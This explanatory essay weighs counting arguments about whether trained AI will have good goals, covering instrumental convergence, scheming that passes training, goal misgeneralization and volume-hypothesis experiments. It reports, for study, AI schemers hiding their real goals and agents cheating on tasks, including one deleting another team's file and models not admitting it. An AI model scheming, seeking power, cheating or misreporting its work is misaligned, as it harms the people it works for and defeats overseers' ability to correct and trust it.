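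A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay gave a simpler example of evidence outweighing a count of possibilities. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that it lands heads about 60 percent of the time.

### Every arrangement of the solar system

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Yudkowsky gave an extreme example of spreading probability evenly. He said that people who claim to be very unsure about the future should consider most molecular configurations of the solar system equally probable. Nearly all of those configurations contain no humans, so these people should be almost certain that humans will be gone. He added that things are "not actually that bad" and that the example only illustrates his point.

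Someone in 1900 who treated all possible arrangements of the solar system in 2000 as equally likely would have been practically certain that it would contain no people, but it contained about six billion. The same method predicts that there will be no people one second from now, whether or not anyone builds an AI, so it provides no evidence about AI. The solar system of 2000 developed out of the solar system of 1900, so a sensible forecaster would have been unsure about how it would develop, rather than treating every arrangement of its molecules as equally likely.

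Patel objected that this was not the most reasonable starting point. Yudkowsky then suggested spreading probability evenly over the computations that something might maximize across the solar system. This is an improvement because it at least assumes that a powerful AI is pursuing something. But Patel asked why all drives should be equally likely when people know what data an AI learns from. Yudkowsky fell back on how little people know, which is a good reason to consider a wide range of possibilities but not to treat them as equally likely.

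The question he drew from the example, "what is the space under which you are unsure?", is more useful than the example itself. Anyone who forecasts from ignorance has to answer it, including someone who says the odds are fifty-fifty.

### Random desires and the pursuit of power

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow answers Yudkowsky's question explicitly and works out what follows. Gallow tests the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. MIRI uses a similar idea to argue that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to take what people need to live. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence called Sia has randomly selected desires, and asks what she would do.

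Gallow gives each possible world a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The forecaster expects the same number for every world, thinks the true number is as likely to be above that expectation as below it by any given amount, and learns nothing about one world's number from another's. Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, so if she faces a single choice between seizing a power station and leaving it alone, she is equally likely to do either.

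When Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions, Gallow finds that she is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If her desires for the prizes are independent and follow the same distribution, the first prize has a 1 in 5 chance of being her favorite, so she will probably wait.

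An option that leads to more choices later may not help an agent survive or gain power. Gallow imagines that Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, she has eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably play. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, new technology or greater intelligence, and concludes that the three biases give Bostrom's fears weak support at best.

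Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people reach their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much effort and would probably fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also challenges the step from the value of power to its pursuit. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes even the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing that rationality in pursuing goals does not require an agent to preserve them.

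The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. Tarsney also assumes random goals, and that swapping how much an agent values any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, a symmetry much like the ones Jaynes used. If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But most real choices involve giving something up, and in those cases the symmetry may not be enough to predict what the agent will do.

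Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. It can either rule one out and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to 25 percent and leave the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the rest will rule out the one it hates, while an agent that likes only one will raise the chance of that one. Tarsney's symmetry allows nearly all agents to be of the first kind, or nearly all to be of the second, so we cannot use it to predict which option a random agent will choose.

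Gallow and Tarsney reach different results partly because they divide up outcomes differently. Gallow treats the same prize won by two different acts as two worlds, since Sia might care how she got it. Tarsney allows different acts to lead to the same outcome, which is the only way one option can include everything another offers. Tarsney also argues that the appeal of power is most predictable when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly total control, which would serve almost any goal. MIRI fears that situation, so Gallow's result does not refute its argument.

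Neither philosopher argues that real AI systems will have random goals. In a LessWrong discussion of the draft, Gallow agreed that the way to object was to challenge how the paper spreads probability over desires, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. The paper mentions, but sets aside, one reason to prefer a different distribution, which is that an AI trained to perform a task might be more likely to want to perform that task than to have any other particular desire.

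## What training does to the odds

Patel objected to treating every drive as equally likely because an AI is trained. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's numbers so that its outputs score better on chosen data or tasks, which seems unlike a random lottery draw. Yudkowsky thought that people, unlike the alien who had watched 10,000 planets, could say only that an AI will land in "some random weird place around this loss function", the formula that scores the network during training.

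A draw from "around" a training target is very different from a draw from all possible minds, and good outcomes might be much less rare there. Yudkowsky also thinks people can learn a lot from a few cases. Having seen what evolution did to humans, he wouldn't be surprised by aliens who felt a surge of pleasure during mating, or who had some equivalent of ice cream. He said that seeing two or three alien species would give people a much better idea of the next one. Developers have now trained a great many networks, so they have samples too, though none from a superintelligence.

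### Long odds and strong selection

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the starting odds of good goals by how strongly training favors them. Suppose there is one possible AI with good goals for every million with bad ones. A factor of 10³ leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1 against good goals, but a factor of 10⁸ makes them 100 to 1 in favor.

Training can easily improve the odds by a large factor if it can distinguish good goals from bad ones. If each independent test rejects half the remaining AIs with bad goals and none of those with good goals, ten tests improve the odds by a factor of about 1,000, and 27 tests by more than 10⁸. But a test that both kinds of AI pass equally often doesn't change the odds, so a billion such tests would leave them at a million to one against.

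Scheming is therefore the hardest case for an optimist. A schemer gives the right answers in training whatever it really wants. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* made this point and concluded that every goal is compatible with good performance if the AI is capable enough to scheme, but doubted that this was a good way to think about the language models of the time.

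### Four-digit addition

When Belrose and Pope wrote that essay in 2024, the argument was mostly about what people should have expected of neural networks in general. Their parody of Carlsmith's case for scheming concerns overfitting, or merely memorizing the training examples. A network that overfits can do anything on new examples, so there are many more ways to overfit than to generalize.

Their numbers come from an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10⁸ possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to assign an answer to every problem, right or wrong, is about 430 million digits long. The network trained on 992 problems, and keeping only the assignments that get all 992 right shortens that number by about 4,300 digits. An assignment picked at random from those left would solve about one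 in 20,000 of the other problems. Going by the count alone, we would expect the network to fail on almost all sums it hasn't seen, but networks trained this way do generalize to new sums.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad solutions. The researchers "poisoned" networks by also rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples. The poisoned networks fit their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing would score 50. A normally trained network scored 98.5 percent. The bad solutions were often close to the good one in parameter space, the space of all possible settings of a network's numbers, yet ordinary training did not find them.

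Carlsmith replied that overfitting had deserved significant weight before anyone saw the results of training. He imagined knowing only that a man called Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese food is a sensible guess. Suppose we then learn that Bob spent another day playing golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues was misleading about Bob's leisure, but that reveals little about his taste in food. Similarly, the failure of the overfitting argument is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes training avoid overfitting also makes it avoid scheming. Carlsmith thought a preference for simplicity was the obvious candidate, but worried that it might favor schemers, which can have very simple goals.

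This is a good reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't justify near-certainty based on a count. Carlsmith himself wrote that good evidence about what training favors could quickly outweigh the count.

Another commenter, who admitted to not knowing the history well, suspected that networks avoid overfitting only because researchers failed a few times and then found techniques to prevent it. Nobody has yet found techniques that prevent scheming, and Yudkowsky thinks people may get only one chance. The point about chances is stronger than the historical one, because a developer can detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples and then safely try again, whereas a successful schemer would pass the test.

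### Counting settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that the parody counts functions, meaning complete assignments of answers to problems, when it should count the programs or network settings that compute them. Many more of these compute a simple function than a complex one, because a short program leaves room for extra code that does nothing.

In the addition example, storing 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits. Suppose a program that really adds takes 1,000. If all programs have the same length, each bit that a program doesn't need doubles the number of ways to write it, so the programs that add outnumber those that memorize by roughly 2 to the power of 13,000. Someone who counts programs this way would therefore predict that the network will learn to add, so the parody no longer works against them.

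Hubinger said that his counting arguments for deception had always been about network settings. A critic asked how he could make such arguments when nobody knew enough about the settings to count them. He answered that he used simplified substitutes, such as a measure that favors programs needing less computation. That is a reasonable way to explore the question, but the results are only as reliable as the substitute.

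Counting programs doesn't clearly favor good goals, either. The commenter who raised scheming imagined a program that takes its goal from whatever random bits come next. It is shorter than a program that specifies helpfulness as the goal, so there are more versions of it, and nearly all of them have goals nobody intended. But a deceptive AI needs extra computation to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. The commenter accepted this as evidence against doom but thought it might be extremely weak. How these considerations balance depends on how real networks work.

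### How much room a behavior fills

Since 2024, researchers have begun to measure what the two sides were guessing about. Much of the work tests the "volume hypothesis", which holds that parameter settings that fit the training data and generalize fill far more space than those that fit it but don't generalize. If so, almost any method of finding a fit will probably find one that generalizes.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) starts from a trained network and changes its parameters in random directions until its behavior differs by a set amount. It uses the distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the network behaves almost the same. A poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million parameters had a smaller region than a normal one, as the hypothesis predicts.

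Scherlis and Belrose also estimated the chance that random starting numbers would produce a near copy of Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about 1 in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. Training produced Pythia 31M despite these odds. The LessWrong critic imagined much better odds, 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, that a random network would be friendly. However, Scherlis and Belrose's estimate covers only the region around one network, and other regions may contain language models just as good. They also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

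Measuring one region at a time also misses how much space solutions of one kind can fill together. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that this total can be large even if each solution fills little space, provided there are enough of them. A pessimist would expect strange goals to fit this pattern.

The volume hypothesis does not hold for every network. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network that theorists often use. They proved that the hypothesis holds when the network is deep enough for its width but fails when it is wide enough for its depth. In the wide case, good generalization requires gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's numbers to reduce its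 error.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares gradient descent with something very close to a real lottery. It uses small networks in which every parameter is either +1 or −1, and estimates how many settings of the parameters fit all the training images and how well those settings do on new images. The table gives the results for a network of about 76,000 parameters on recognizing handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10 percent.

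| Training images | Typical random setting that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Even the random settings do much better than guessing, and they improve quickly with more data. This is evidence that special training techniques aren't the only reason networks generalize, although researchers did choose the network's design. Gradient descent does better still, but its advantage mostly shrinks as the data grow. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the design and the training method both matter, and they caution that their networks are unlike the large ones in use today.

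These experiments undermine any argument that treats a trained network as a random draw from everything it could compute. Pakman and colleagues scored each setting on 10,000 test images with known answers, so the experiments don't show which goals training favors. An honest AI and a schemer might fit the training data equally well, and none of these experiments compares the share of possible settings that would produce each. Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates like theirs will eventually help detect scheming.

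### Proteins and junk food

Critics and defenders of the lottery argument both appeal to evolution. Gyges (2026) explains that the creationists' protein calculation is wrong because it gives the chance of getting the whole protein at once, while evolution keeps what works and modifies it. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in the eye are about 96 percent alike, so one is easy to reach from the other. Gyges argues that developers also move in small steps, from human data and existing AI systems, and that things go badly wrong only if they misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand what they have.

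Gyges believes that counting has always been the core of MIRI's case, and there is some evidence for this. In 2013, MIRI published a post in which Yudkowsky warned that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing people consider worthwhile. But MIRI's more recent case in *The Problem* doesn't depend on the AI's goals being random. MIRI argues that training gives an AI proxies, which are goals that went along with success in training but can stop doing so later. For example, natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

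MIRI concedes that deep learning is "much less random than natural selection" at finding solutions that work. But it claims that both processes find simple solutions first and build on them, so both can produce a capable mind that doesn't want what the process selected for. This is a better argument than the lottery analogy, and the comparison with creationism doesn't refute it. Evolution was extremely good at producing eyes that see, but much less good at producing people who care about spreading their genes. In terms of Bayes' rule, training can multiply the odds of good performance by an enormous factor and the odds of good goals by only a small one.

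It is less clear how reassuring the human case is. Patel thought humans had stayed fairly close to what evolution selected for, and that an AI equally close to its training target might make a good world. Yudkowsky asked how a good world could come from predicting text as well as possible. Patel answered that developers also train AI on human feedback and might use other alignment methods.

Developers have a further advantage over evolution because they can look for situations in which a proxy fails and add them to the training. Evolution could not prepare our ancestors for junk food before it existed.

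### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues give a small example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to go right instead. Both goals earned the same reward in training. Placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected the problem.

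A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that training on the new episodes could have failed. The agent learned the intended rule, even though an astronomical number of bizarre rules would also have fit those episodes. The commenter took this as evidence against the claim that training fails to instill the intended goal because so many goals can perform well. Another commenter replied that, by any reasonable measure of what networks tend to learn, the unwanted generalizations still vastly outnumber the wanted ones. The first commenter asked why that didn't also rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants, which work only because networks often generalize as people want.

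Belrose and Pope argue that training can succeed in this way without singling out one true inner goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Natural selection doesn't favor aiming at flies over aiming at small black dots, because in the frog's world the dots are usually flies. Belrose and Pope think this doesn't matter, because selection only has to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. The same standard works for the coin agent once its training includes coins in different places.

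It is harder to apply to a superintelligence, which could create situations that no one thought to include in training. In the coin experiment, the researchers also knew exactly what they wanted, could see the agent going the wrong way, and could retrain it. Developers of a superintelligence might lack these advantages. MIRI expects some problems to appear only once an AI is too powerful for developers to get a second try.

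### Cheating in 2026

AI models in 2026 don't behave at random, but they don't reliably behave as their developers intend either. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December, includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8 percent. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that cheating was unrelated to capability, and its researchers blame training methods, CyberScoop reports. This suggests that developers can change the odds considerably,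 at least for behavior they can observe. But a model that rarely gets caught cheating could have good goals or could be good at avoiding detection, and the second explanation becomes harder to rule out as AI gets more capable. Asking the models doesn't help much, since AISI found that they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.
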